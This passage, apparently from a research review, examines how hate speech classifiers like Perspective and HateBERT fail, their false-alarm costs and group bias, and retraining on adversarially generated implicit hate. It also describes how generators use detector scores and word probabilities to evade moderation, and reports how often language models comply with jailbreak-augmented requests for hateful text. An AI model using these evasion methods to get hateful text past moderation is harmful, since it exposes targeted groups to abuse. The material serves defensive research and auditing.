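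A researcher could ask a general model two separate questions to test whether it fails to infer the message or applies the policy differently. The first is what the writer wants readers to conclude, and the second is whether a given policy prohibits that message. If the model answers the first question correctly but still passes the text, it is misapplying the policy, or at least interpreting it differently.

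### What a lower threshold costs

Lowering the threshold reduces misses, but most posts are harmless, so even a small increase in the false-alarm rate wrongly flags many more of them. For example, a site might have 100,000 restaurant reviews, of which 1,000 contain a veiled complaint. The detection and false-alarm rates below are invented.

| Threshold | Complaints caught | Kind reviews flagged | Precision on the site | Precision on a half-and-half test |
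|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 (50%) | 495 (0.5%) | 50% | 99% |
| Medium | 800 (80%) | 4,950 (5%) | 14% | 94% |
| Low | 900 (90%) | 14,850 (15%) | 6% | 86% |

Going from the high threshold to the medium one catches 300 more complaints but flags 4,455 more kind reviews, about 15 for each extra complaint. The next step flags 99 more kind reviews for each extra complaint. This isn't obvious from the last column, because a test with equal numbers of complaints and kind reviews has far too few kind ones.

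Published results can mislead in the same way. On the original *HateBench* texts, 46% of which are hateful, Becker and colleagues report a precision of .823 and a recall of .854 for OpenAI's newest moderation model. These figures imply that the model flagged about 16% of the harmless texts. If 1% of posts were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 5%. Everyday posts contain less profanity than these texts, so actual precision should be higher, but probably well below .823.

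A detector's score can be misleading too. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's scores assume equal amounts of toxic and harmless text. Even if a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance that a comment is toxic under that assumption, it would mean only about a 4% chance on a site where 1% of comments are toxic, because the odds would fall from 4:1 to 4:99.

Some detectors are also more sensitive to the threshold than others. Becker and colleagues found that TweetHate's F1 hardly changes over a wide range of thresholds, while the F1 of Perspective and OpenAI's newest moderation model drops steeply on either side of the best setting. A threshold that works well on one dataset may therefore work poorly on another.

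A general model that outputs only "hateful" or "safe" has no threshold to adjust, but it can still favour one label. Kath and colleagues describe research in which models tuned on human preferences, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too many texts abusive, while models trained only to follow instructions labelled too few. Each type of model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts, so rewording the prompt may not be enough to correct the bias.

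### Who bears the false alarms

False alarms don't fall evenly on all writers. If 5,000 of the 99,000 kind reviews are in a regional dialect and the medium threshold flags 20% of them, those reviews account for 1,000 of the 4,950 false alarms. Dialect writers then produce about 5% of the kind reviews but receive about 20% of the false alarms, even though the site's overall false alarm rate is still 5%.

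Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. Jigsaw's own early tests showed that a man could get a toxic score just for saying he was gay. Perspective also missed much of the hate directed at marginalised groups, so their members can lose harmless posts to the filter and still see abuse.

Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern in their replication. Eight of the nine detectors did badly on texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 of these texts as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508, a precision of about 15%. One text that the detectors wrongly flagged was by a writer who was glad to be gay.

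The counts add up to 595 flagged texts, but the study's new dataset has only 314 texts about gay people and the original has at most 324, so the figures must cover something broader or contain an error. The problem was also absent when the researchers checked the original study's results, and they attribute it to their own thresholds. Those thresholds gave the best F1 on the whole dataset, which shows that thresholds chosen for overall performance can work badly for a particular group.

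Language also affects classifier scores. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at .10 and the same insult in English at .97. Another study found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A single threshold for all languages would expose Hindi speakers to more abuse and remove more harmless German posts.

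Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from their language models' training data. Because Perspective flags some communities' harmless writing too often, this filtering also removes their ordinary speech, and the resulting models may understand it less well. Evaluating the models with Perspective is unlikely to reveal the loss.

Perspective's record may look worse than its competitors' partly because Jigsaw published more about it, including its own evidence of bias. Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating the amount of criticism Perspective receives as proof that closed systems are better. Replacing Perspective could make the errors harder to see without making them less common, especially if the new provider doesn't report false alarms by group and language.

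## Retraining detectors on generated messages

Researchers can retrain a detector on the messages it misses. Retraining usually helps the detector find more implicit hate, but it can also make the detector flag more harmless text.

### From human attackers to a language model

The "build it, break it, fix it" cycle comes from secure programming, where some people write software and others look for flaws in it. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) adapted it to offensive language, retraining their detector after each round of attacks by crowdworkers. The workers could earn five points in a session, with two tries at each, and saw the detector's output after every try. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 1.6 in the third, so the detector became harder to fool. But it had improved mainly against the kind of attack it was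 trained on. When workers could write replies within a conversation, and so make an innocent sentence offensive through its context, their average rose to 2.89, even though the detector had been retrained again.

Ocampo and colleagues replaced the human attackers with their generator. In each of three rounds, they collected 870 messages that people had confirmed as implicit hate and that counted as hard for HateBERT. They added equal numbers of harmless and explicitly hateful messages, drawn at random from ISHate, and retrained HateBERT on the mixture. The generator then attacked the retrained model.

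### Three rounds on HateBERT

The ISHate test set has 186 implicit messages. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, so they are approximate.

| Version of HateBERT | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implicit messages found | Other messages labelled implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .50 | .56 | .53 | 104 | 104 |
| After round 1 | .43 | .82 | .56 | 153 | 202 |
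| After round 2 | .45 | .82 | .58 | 153 | 186 |
| After round 3 | .36 | .82 | .50 | 153 | 271 |

After the first round of retraining, the detector found about 49 more implicit messages but also wrongly labeled about 98 more messages as implicit. The next two rounds used another 1,740 checked messages without raising recall. F1 was highest after the second round, but the gain over the first is small enough to be due to chance. After the third round, F1 was lower than at the start.

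When Ocampo and colleagues read through the errors, they found some explicit hate labelled implicit, as well as false alarms on harmless messages. One harmless message was about a fast-running animal, and HateBERT may have flagged it because people also use the word "animal" as an insult.

For a moderator, retraining would mean fewer missed hateful messages but more false alarms. Of the 2,681 harmless messages in the test set, the original HateBERT labelled about 280 as hateful of either kind. That number rose to about 400 after round one and about 480 after round three. The number of hateful messages it labelled harmless fell from about 260 to 170 in round one and then hardly changed. The first round therefore caught about 85 more hateful messages but added about 120 false alarms. Between rounds one and three, the detector raised about 80 more false alarms and caught almost no additional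 hateful messages.

Whether the first round of retraining was worthwhile for a site depends on how common hateful messages are there. They make up 39% of this test set. If they made up 1% of posts, the same changes in error rates would mean about 90 extra false alarms for each additional hateful message caught. A developer using this method would probably do best to stop after one or two rounds, and would need false-alarm figures to decide when.

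### Why training on misses adds false alarms

The generator searches only for implicit hate that HateBERT fails to label as such, not for harmless messages that HateBERT wrongly flags. Nearly all the new information therefore pushes the detector toward labeling more messages as implicit hate.

The random harmless messages do little to balance this. With the usual training loss, the correction to the right label's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that label. For a hard message, *p* is below one third, so 1 − *p* is above two thirds. For an ordinary harmless message that HateBERT labels correctly with a probability of .95, 1 − *p* is .05. Each hard message therefore starts out with more than 13 times the influence of such a harmless message.

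A comparison by Dinan and colleagues supports this explanation. They collected a second set of 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no detector to beat, and mixed both sets with nine times as many safe messages. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the original detector had a precision of .853 and a recall of .815. Training on the second set barely changed recall (.820) and lowered precision only to .822. Training on messages that had beaten the detector raised recall to .861 but cut precision to .714, or about 4.5 extra false alarms for each extra offensive comment caught. The amount of new data was the same, so the loss of precision came mostly from choosing messages the detector had missed, and the added safe messages did not prevent it.

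A better remedy is to add harmless messages that closely resemble the hateful ones. Suppose a complaint detector misses "The evening gave me a new respect for my own cooking", and its developer retrains it on many similar complaints. "The evening gave me a new respect for Thai cooking" is praise, but nothing in the new data separates the two sentences, so the detector may start flagging both. Adding the second sentence, labelled as praise, forces the detector to use the words that distinguish them.

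In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) retrained a hate speech detector over four rounds on about 41,000 new entries. Twenty trained annotators wrote the entries, trying to make the detector miss hate or flag harmless text. From the second round on, half of the entries were copies of the other half, edited just enough to reverse the label, for example by replacing a protected group with the local council.

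The test set was HateCheck, a separate collection of 3,728 short messages, 69% of them hateful. The first detector classified 60% of the messages correctly. After training on round one, which had no near-twins, the detector classified 91% of the hateful messages correctly but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than before. Two more rounds, with near-twins, raised both figures, to 95% and 93%.

It is less certain how much of the recovery came from the near-twins. The later rounds also had equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries, while 65% of round one was hateful. In round two, the annotators received a list of known weaknesses to exploit, similar to those that HateCheck tests, so the test was not fully independent. Still, near-twins are the most promising addition to a program like Ocampo and colleagues'. They would require more human checking, since a small change can easily fail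 to reverse the meaning.

### A better detector or a lower threshold

A developer can also raise recall without retraining, by lowering the threshold. To show that retraining HateBERT did more than this, Ocampo and colleagues would need to lower the original version's threshold for "implicit hate" until it also found 82% of the implicit messages, then compare the two versions' precision. They don't report this comparison, and the small rise in F1 is not enough to show it.

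AUC avoids the problem. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hateful message higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives .50 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Lowering the threshold doesn't affect AUC because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

Hartvigsen and colleagues measured how much training on ToxiGen improves detectors, using AUC. They trained HateBERT on statements generated with ALICE to fool a detector, on an equal number generated by ordinary sampling, and on both sets together. Three of the four test sets contain text written by people: Social Bias Frames (social media posts), *Latent Hatred*, and DynaHate (built by Vidgen and colleagues).

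| Test set | Before | ALICE only | Ordinary sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | .60 | .66 | .65 | .71 |
| *Latent Hatred* | .60 | .60 | .61 | .67 |
| DynaHate | .47 | .54 | .59 | .66 |
| ToxiGen's own test set | .57 | .93 | .88 | .96 |

The gains on human-written text come from better ranking, not a lower threshold, and they occurred even though the training labels, taken from the prompts, were unreliable. But an AUC near .70 is still poor, since the detector would rank a harmless message above a hateful one about three times in ten. A RoBERTa classifier gained less than HateBERT on two of the three human-written sets. Its AUC rose from .65 to .70, from .57 to .66 and from .49 to .54. The paper's headline claim of 7 to 19 point gains applies only to HateBERT.

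Steering the text to fool a detector seems to have added little. Training on ALICE's statements helped HateBERT more than training on statements generated without ALICE when tested on ToxiGen's own test set, but on the human-written sets the average AUC was .60 with ALICE and .62 without. For RoBERTa, training with ALICE's statements scored 1 to 3 points higher. Both detectors did best when trained on both sets of statements, perhaps only because this doubled the training data.

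### Learning hate or learning the generator's style

Training on ToxiGen raised HateBERT's AUC by .39 on ToxiGen's test set and by an average of .12 on the human-written test sets. HateBERT had scored about equally badly on all of them before training, so more than two thirds of its gain on ToxiGen was specific to text like ToxiGen's. Some of that may come from learning GPT-3's style, and some from learning ToxiGen's subjects, sentence lengths and criteria for toxicity.

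Detectors can also learn the habits of the people who wrote their training data. Vidgen and colleagues found that their detector did well when the same annotators had written the training and test entries, and much worse on entries by annotators it had not seen. The annotators' instructions mattered too. A detector trained only on round one had an F1 of .92 on other entries from that round but only .52 on round four, when annotators had to draw on real hate forums. One language model using one method may well produce less variety than twenty people, so the problem is likely to be at least as serious with generated text.

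Wen and colleagues tested whether training a detector on one generator's output helps it detect another's. Their baseline was a RoBERTa classifier trained on BAD, a set of conversations in which crowdworkers provoked older chatbots into toxic replies. They then added toxic replies from GPT-3.5 to the training data, and in another version they also added replies from the LLaMA model they had trained to evade detection. The table shows recall on toxic replies.

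| Training data | BAD | GPT-3.5 | Trained LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAD | 75.2% | 35.9% | 9.8% |
| BAD and GPT-3.5 | 76.3% | 80.1% | 71.6% |
| BAD and both generators | 78.2% | 82.3% | 78.7% |

Recall on the LLaMA model's replies rose from about 10% to 72% before the classifier was trained on any of them. This is the best direct evidence of transfer to a new generator, but the two generators are closely related because Wen and colleagues had first trained the LLaMA model on replies written by GPT-3.5.

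The table also leaves out false alarms. Every generated reply added to the training data was toxic, so the classifier could have learned to flag anything written like GPT-3.5, which would give it 100% recall. This would have been easy to check by running the retrained classifier on the replies that annotators had judged non-toxic, about 43% of those from GPT-3.5 and 41% of those from LLaMA. The results would show how much of the gain comes from recognizing toxicity.

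The Chinese study is more reassuring on this point. Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on generated toxic text and human-written harmless text, then tested it on toxic and harmless posts written by humans. A detector that had learned only to recognise generated text would have labelled nearly all these posts harmless, giving an accuracy of about 33%, because two thirds of each test set was toxic. Qwen3-8B scored 91.97%, so it must have learned a good deal about toxicity itself.

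The same model trained on a mixture of five public datasets scored 90.83%. The difference comes entirely from one of the five test sets, a collection of cyberbullying posts, on which the detector scored 93.7% when trained on generated text and 84.9% when trained on public data. On the other four, it averaged 91.5% with generated text and 92.3% with public data. Generated text was thus roughly as useful as human-written text here, but not clearly better.

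The test also favoured the generated text somewhat, because the generator had been trained on toxic posts from the same five datasets. Kang and colleagues removed direct overlaps, but a sixth dataset would have been a stricter test. Detectors trained on human-written data often perform badly on other datasets too. Training on the offensive-language dataset COLD gave 94.3% accuracy on COLD but 50.9% on another of the five.

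There is less evidence about new target groups, because none of these studies reports training a detector on messages about some groups and testing it on others. DynaHate allows a partial test, since it includes hundreds of entries about refugees, who are not among ToxiGen's 13 groups. Scoring HateBERT separately on those entries would show whether it had learned something general about hostility or mainly stereotypes about the groups it was trained on.

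### Other ways to train for implicit hate

Several newer methods change how the detector learns instead of searching for messages it misses. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to give related texts similar embeddings and unrelated texts different ones. One such method, ConPrompt, pairs each machine-written statement with the examples in the prompt that produced it. The AmpleHate encoder looks for the target of a message and models how the rest of the text relates to that target.

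Other methods use large language models. HARE guides the model with explanations of why a message is hateful. DuPL lists the parts of a message that might be hateful, generates arguments about each one and then classifies the message. Wang and colleagues compared these methods with their own system, which sends different kinds of comment to different methods.

| Method | Accuracy, Social Bias Frames | Accuracy, *Latent Hatred* |
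|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 68.1% | 62.9% |
| ConPrompt | 67.7% | 59.5% |
| AmpleHate | 74.7% | 66.7% |
| HARE | 66.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 75.4% | 64.5% |
| DuPL | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Wang and colleagues' system | 82.3% | 69.6% |

Neither contrastive training nor HARE's explanations improved on HateBERT on these English datasets. The comparison may be unfair to the encoders, which had only 800 training messages per dataset. Wang and colleagues also appear to have built all of them on ordinary BERT, which would remove the benefit of any specialized pretraining. AmpleHate still did about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that identifying the target helps even in a small model.

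DuPL's structured argument helps, but the method took 6.4 seconds per comment on Social Bias Frames, compared with 0.05 seconds for ConPrompt. Wang and colleagues also compared DoAug, which has a language model paraphrase existing training messages. Its accuracy on *Latent Hatred* was only 56.6%. They blame this partly on models refusing to write hateful paraphrases, which leaves some kinds of hate out of the training data.

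Explanations can also help in training without any new hateful messages. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) gave a language model a post and the definitions of the possible labels, and had it write an explanation for each label. They then trained the model to prefer the explanation for the correct label. If the post were a restaurant review, the model would learn to prefer "this implies that the food was worse than home cooking, so it is a complaint" to "this praises home cooking, so it is not a complaint".

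A Llama model trained this way on only 256 examples per label reached an average F1 of .69 on the three labels of *Latent Hatred*, compared with .62 for the same model trained on all the data without explanations. On HateXplain, the model trained on the full data did better, scoring .72 against .64 for the one trained with explanations.

The advantage on *Latent Hatred* may not be due to the explanations alone. The few-shot model had equal numbers of examples for each label, while only about 5% of the full dataset is explicit hate. Because the average score counts all three labels equally, a model that has seen enough examples of the rarest label has an advantage. The explanation-trained model had also been trained earlier on another collection of toxic posts with explanations. Training on all the data with the labels balanced would be a fairer comparison.

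A model that reasons from a written policy may need no retraining, since the operator can change the rules by editing the text. In the closest test here, Nghiem and colleagues gave general models only the label definitions. On *Latent Hatred*, GPT-4.1 scored .60 and GPT-5-chat .51, compared with .61 for ModernBERT, a small encoder trained on the full dataset. Adding 16 labelled examples to the prompt raised the two GPT models' scores to .63 and .60, but lowered them from .57 and .58 to .38 and .40 when the task was to classify implicit hate into six types.

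These are short definitions, not full moderation policies, and newer models may do better. The scores also depend on the labels. ModernBERT learned from thousands of decisions by the *Latent Hatred* annotators, so it could copy their habits, even where these departed from their own definitions. A model given only the definitions can't do this. The ISHate team disagreed with many of those decisions, so a model could apply the definitions sensibly and still be marked wrong.

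## Who can generate such text and how it is released

Ocampo and colleagues' method requires a language model that will write hateful text, the model's next-word probabilities, repeated access to a detector's scores, and real messages to imitate. Companies and researchers can restrict all of these, but doing so also hinders people who test detectors for honest reasons.

### What the method needs

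Generating such text depends mainly on having the model and the seed examples. Plain prompting needs nothing else, and its valid yield was nearly as high as that of the full combined score. Access to scores would probably matter more against a better detector than HateBERT, because fewer messages would get past it without them.

A company that hosts a language model can limit the word probabilities it returns. OpenAI already did this when Hartvigsen and colleagues built ToxiGen, so they could use only the 100 most probable next words at each step. That still gave the detector plenty of candidates to score. Returning no probabilities would rule out this kind of search on a hosted model, but researchers also use the probabilities to measure how predictable a text is or how confident a model is in its answer. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can see all of its word probabilities.

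Seed examples are harder to restrict. A dataset's owner can ask people to apply for access, but this delays researchers who need varied examples to train a detector and does little to stop someone who takes part in hateful forums and already sees such messages every day.

### Limiting access to a detector

A search uses far more scores than ordinary moderation does. A program that writes a 20-word restaurant review and scores 50 candidates for each word needs 1,000 scores, while a site that checks the finished review needs one. Becker and colleagues report that Perspective's free tier allows 60 requests a minute, so the 1,000 scores would take about 17 minutes.

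The same limit seriously hinders auditors. At 60 requests a minute, scoring the 5.9 million texts that Hartmann and colleagues archived would take 68 days. Users could ask for a higher limit, but Hartmann and colleagues describe the criteria for granting even initial access as opaque. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher limits after February 2026, ten months before the service closes.

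A detector can also return labels instead of scores. If one review has a .10 probability of being a complaint and another has .45, a detector with a threshold of .5 labels both "no complaint", so a program can't use the labels to pick the safer one. Labels help even less early in a message, when nearly every fragment is harmless. But returning only labels doesn't fully prevent evasion. In the Chinese study by Kang and colleagues, training with an evasion reward based only on labels still raised miss rates.

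Without scores, auditors can't calculate AUC, try another threshold or distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. The *HateBench* paper doesn't state its thresholds, and Becker and colleagues needed the recorded scores to work them out. Auditors also need to score the same texts more than once. Hartmann and colleagues recount how researchers rescored texts and discovered that an unannounced update to Perspective had changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

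*HateBench* suggests watching for suspicious patterns of requests, since most of its attacks sent the detector more than 100 very similar texts for each message. But a careful test for bias looks much the same. An auditor might send one sentence 34 times, changing only the name of the group, to see whether the score changes. I think the best compromise is to exempt registered auditors under published criteria.

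An attacker may also train an imitation of a detector and query that without limit. The imitations in *HateBench* matched the real detectors on 93% to 96% of texts. But messages altered to fool an imitation got past the real detector only about 20% to 50% of the time, compared with about 97% for the best attack with direct access. Limiting direct access therefore still has some value, but it is impossible for detectors that anyone can download, such as HateBERT and TweetHate.

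### Which models comply

For their September 2026 replication, Becker and colleagues sent 1,836 requests to each of nine language models. The original study had sent the same number to six of them.

| Model | Hateful responses, original study | Hateful responses, replication | Refusals, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 1,137 |
| Four older open models, combined | 2,241 | 3,346 | 344 |
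| GPT-5-nano | Not tested | 0 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | Not tested | 0 | 1,520 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Not tested | 1,253 | 6 |

The fall for the two older OpenAI models is almost certainly real. The language model that labelled the responses tends to label too much text as hateful, so it is unlikely to have missed hundreds of hateful responses from GPT-4. Its labels also matched human labels on 99 of 100 GPT-3.5 responses. If anything, the table understates GPT-4's refusals, because people checked 100 GPT-4 responses and found 17 refusals that the labelling model had marked as non-hateful.

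The rise for the four older open models is much less reliable. Becker and colleagues used the same versions as the original study, so the models can't have become more compliant. The judge's errors explain part of the rise. It disagreed with people on 36 of 100 responses from OPT, one of the four models, mostly by calling harmless text hateful. Becker and colleagues also recorded far fewer refusals from these models than the original study did, but couldn't find out why because the original team had not released the responses it counted as refusals.

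The zeros for GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS also need careful interpretation, because both models answered few requests. Half of the requests asked for something negative about a group, and the other half were neutral or positive. A third of all requests were plain, and the rest included text meant to get around refusals. Each model therefore received 306 plain requests that were neutral or positive. GPT-5-nano answered 315 requests and GPT-OSS answered 316, which suggests that both answered these plain requests and refused nearly everything else, including neutral or positive requests with the added text.

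They may have recognised that text, which was the same as in the original study and already public. The result shows that these models resist direct requests and two known ways of getting round refusals, but not how they would respond to newer ones.

Mistral-Instruct, a small downloadable model with 7 billion parameters, gave hateful responses to 68% of its 1,836 requests. Only 918 requests asked for anything negative, so at least 335 of the hateful responses were to neutral or positive ones. The added text was evidently enough to produce hate by itself. This result covers only one model, and larger or newer models from the same company may behave differently.

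GPT-OSS is also downloadable, so open models don't always comply, but many do. The Anti-Defamation League tested 17 models and concluded that the safeguards of open models fall short on antisemitic and dangerous content, according to *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (Swindle, 2025). Developers also have less control over an open model after release, because nobody can recall downloaded copies and users can train them further. OpenAI, by contrast, can change a hosted model for all its users at once.

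A model's refusal of blunt requests is also a poor guide to whether it will write implicit hate. According to Su and colleagues, safety training suppresses hostile reasoning when users ask for it directly. Yet DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the two subtler versions of every argument in *SoftHateBench*, 9,490 texts in all. Becker and colleagues tested neither requests for subtle text nor any of the strongest models available in late 2026, so compliance in those cases remains an open question.

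Better safeguards can also hinder research. Ocampo and colleagues list the pressure to remove bias from language models among the limitations of their work, because less biased models may write less challenging examples for training detectors.

### What researchers release

Ocampo and colleagues released their generated messages and code publicly on GitHub. Hartvigsen and colleagues did the same and added their seed examples, the human ratings and two detectors trained on ToxiGen. The *SoftHateBench* dataset is also public. The *HateBench* team manually reviews each applicant for access to its data and code, and Becker and colleagues also restrict access to their materials.

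All these researchers knew that others could misuse their work. Hartvigsen and colleagues write that ignoring the possibility "does not make it go away", and that publishing gives the research community a chance to push back. They say they aim to shift power toward the targets of oppression, so they left out groups such as white and heterosexual people. Ocampo and colleagues, who did include white people, admit that their method could help someone generate subtle hate, but argue that better classifiers and new ways of collecting data are still necessary.

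The *HateBench* team sent the draft paper and the labelled data to OpenAI, Jigsaw and the developers of the open detectors so that they could respond to the weaknesses it had found. OpenAI and Jigsaw acknowledged the findings. The team concluded that the benefits of publicising the weaknesses outweigh the risks.

There is little sign so far that the disclosure led to fixes. In the replication, the attacks worked about as well on Perspective as before. Their success rate was about 5 percentage points lower on OpenAI's newer moderation model, but the version tested dates from September 2024 and may predate the disclosure.

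The main case against publication is that an attacker can use released code immediately, while a defender has to retrain a detector, check it and probably accept more false alarms. Some weaknesses may never be repaired, and nobody can withdraw material that others have copied.

How much this matters depends on what the researchers release. A platform can download the same public dataset and block exact copies of its messages, but a generator writes new text each time. The messages are also the part that helps defenders, who can train a detector on them without the generator. In ToxiGen, steering the text to fool a detector added little to the messages' value for training HateBERT. I therefore think the case for sharing checked messages is stronger than the case for sharing a working generator, although Ocampo and colleagues' generator may have given attackers little more than plain prompting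 already did.

Restricting access works only if the restricted package contains what other researchers need. The original *HateBench* materials gave approved applicants the code for the attacks, which is the more dangerous part, but not the code for generating the dataset and testing the detectors. Becker and colleagues had to rewrite that missing code, which is needed to repeat the basic measurements.

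A third option is to publish the results and a general description of the method, without data, code or exact prompts. This gives an attacker the least help, but it also prevents readers from checking the work. For example, readers can't tell whether Ocampo and colleagues' doubtful result for women is a mistake, though anyone with the labelled messages could find out in minutes. Sharing those messages with approved researchers would allow that check without making a generator more widely available.

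### Evidence of real use

There is little evidence that people use language models to spread veiled hate in text. The most detailed source is CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), which covers 307 posts that the nonprofit's analysts judged to be AI-generated and antisemitic. The posts had more than 30 million views, and 98.4% of them dated from June 2025 or later. About 17 of the posts came from one Instagram account and drew nearly a fifth of the views.

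Platforms removed 63.5% of the posts, including 87.3% of those that glorified, justified or called for violence. These figures imply a removal rate of about 52% for the other posts. The posts that stayed online were typically implicit, relying on stereotypes, mockery or coded language. This matches the laboratory finding that moderation catches open hostility more reliably than veiled hostility.

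But most of these posts are videos and images. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube account for 79.2% of them, while X, where text is more common, accounts for only 8.1%. The analysts identified AI content partly by platform labels, watermarks and visual signs of artificial images. Plain text usually has none of these, so the small number of text posts is almost no evidence of how much machine-written text circulates.

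There are a few documented cases involving text. *HateBench* describes GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board. Bots using it wrote 15,000 posts in one day, around 10% of the day's total. That shows how easily a model can produce posts in bulk, but people on that board post open abuse freely, so the bots had no need to hide theirs. The same paper also describes chatbots in OpenAI's public store that users had designed to write hateful posts. It doesn't report whether anyone published what those chatbots wrote.

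Extremist groups also use language models for propaganda. CREST's *Technology evolves the tactics* reports that an ISIS media division has generated text, audio and video in several languages, though this propaganda is not necessarily veiled hate. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, finds that extremists are becoming more skilled and organised in their use of AI but remain significantly behind cybercriminals in sophistication and scale.

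None of these sources documents a campaign that generated implicitly hateful text and used a detector's scores to evade moderation. Such campaigns may be rare, or they may go unnoticed because the text looks human, as most of the ToxiGen statements did to annotators. Companies that host language models or detectors could search their records for such use, but would miss anyone who runs both on a private computer.
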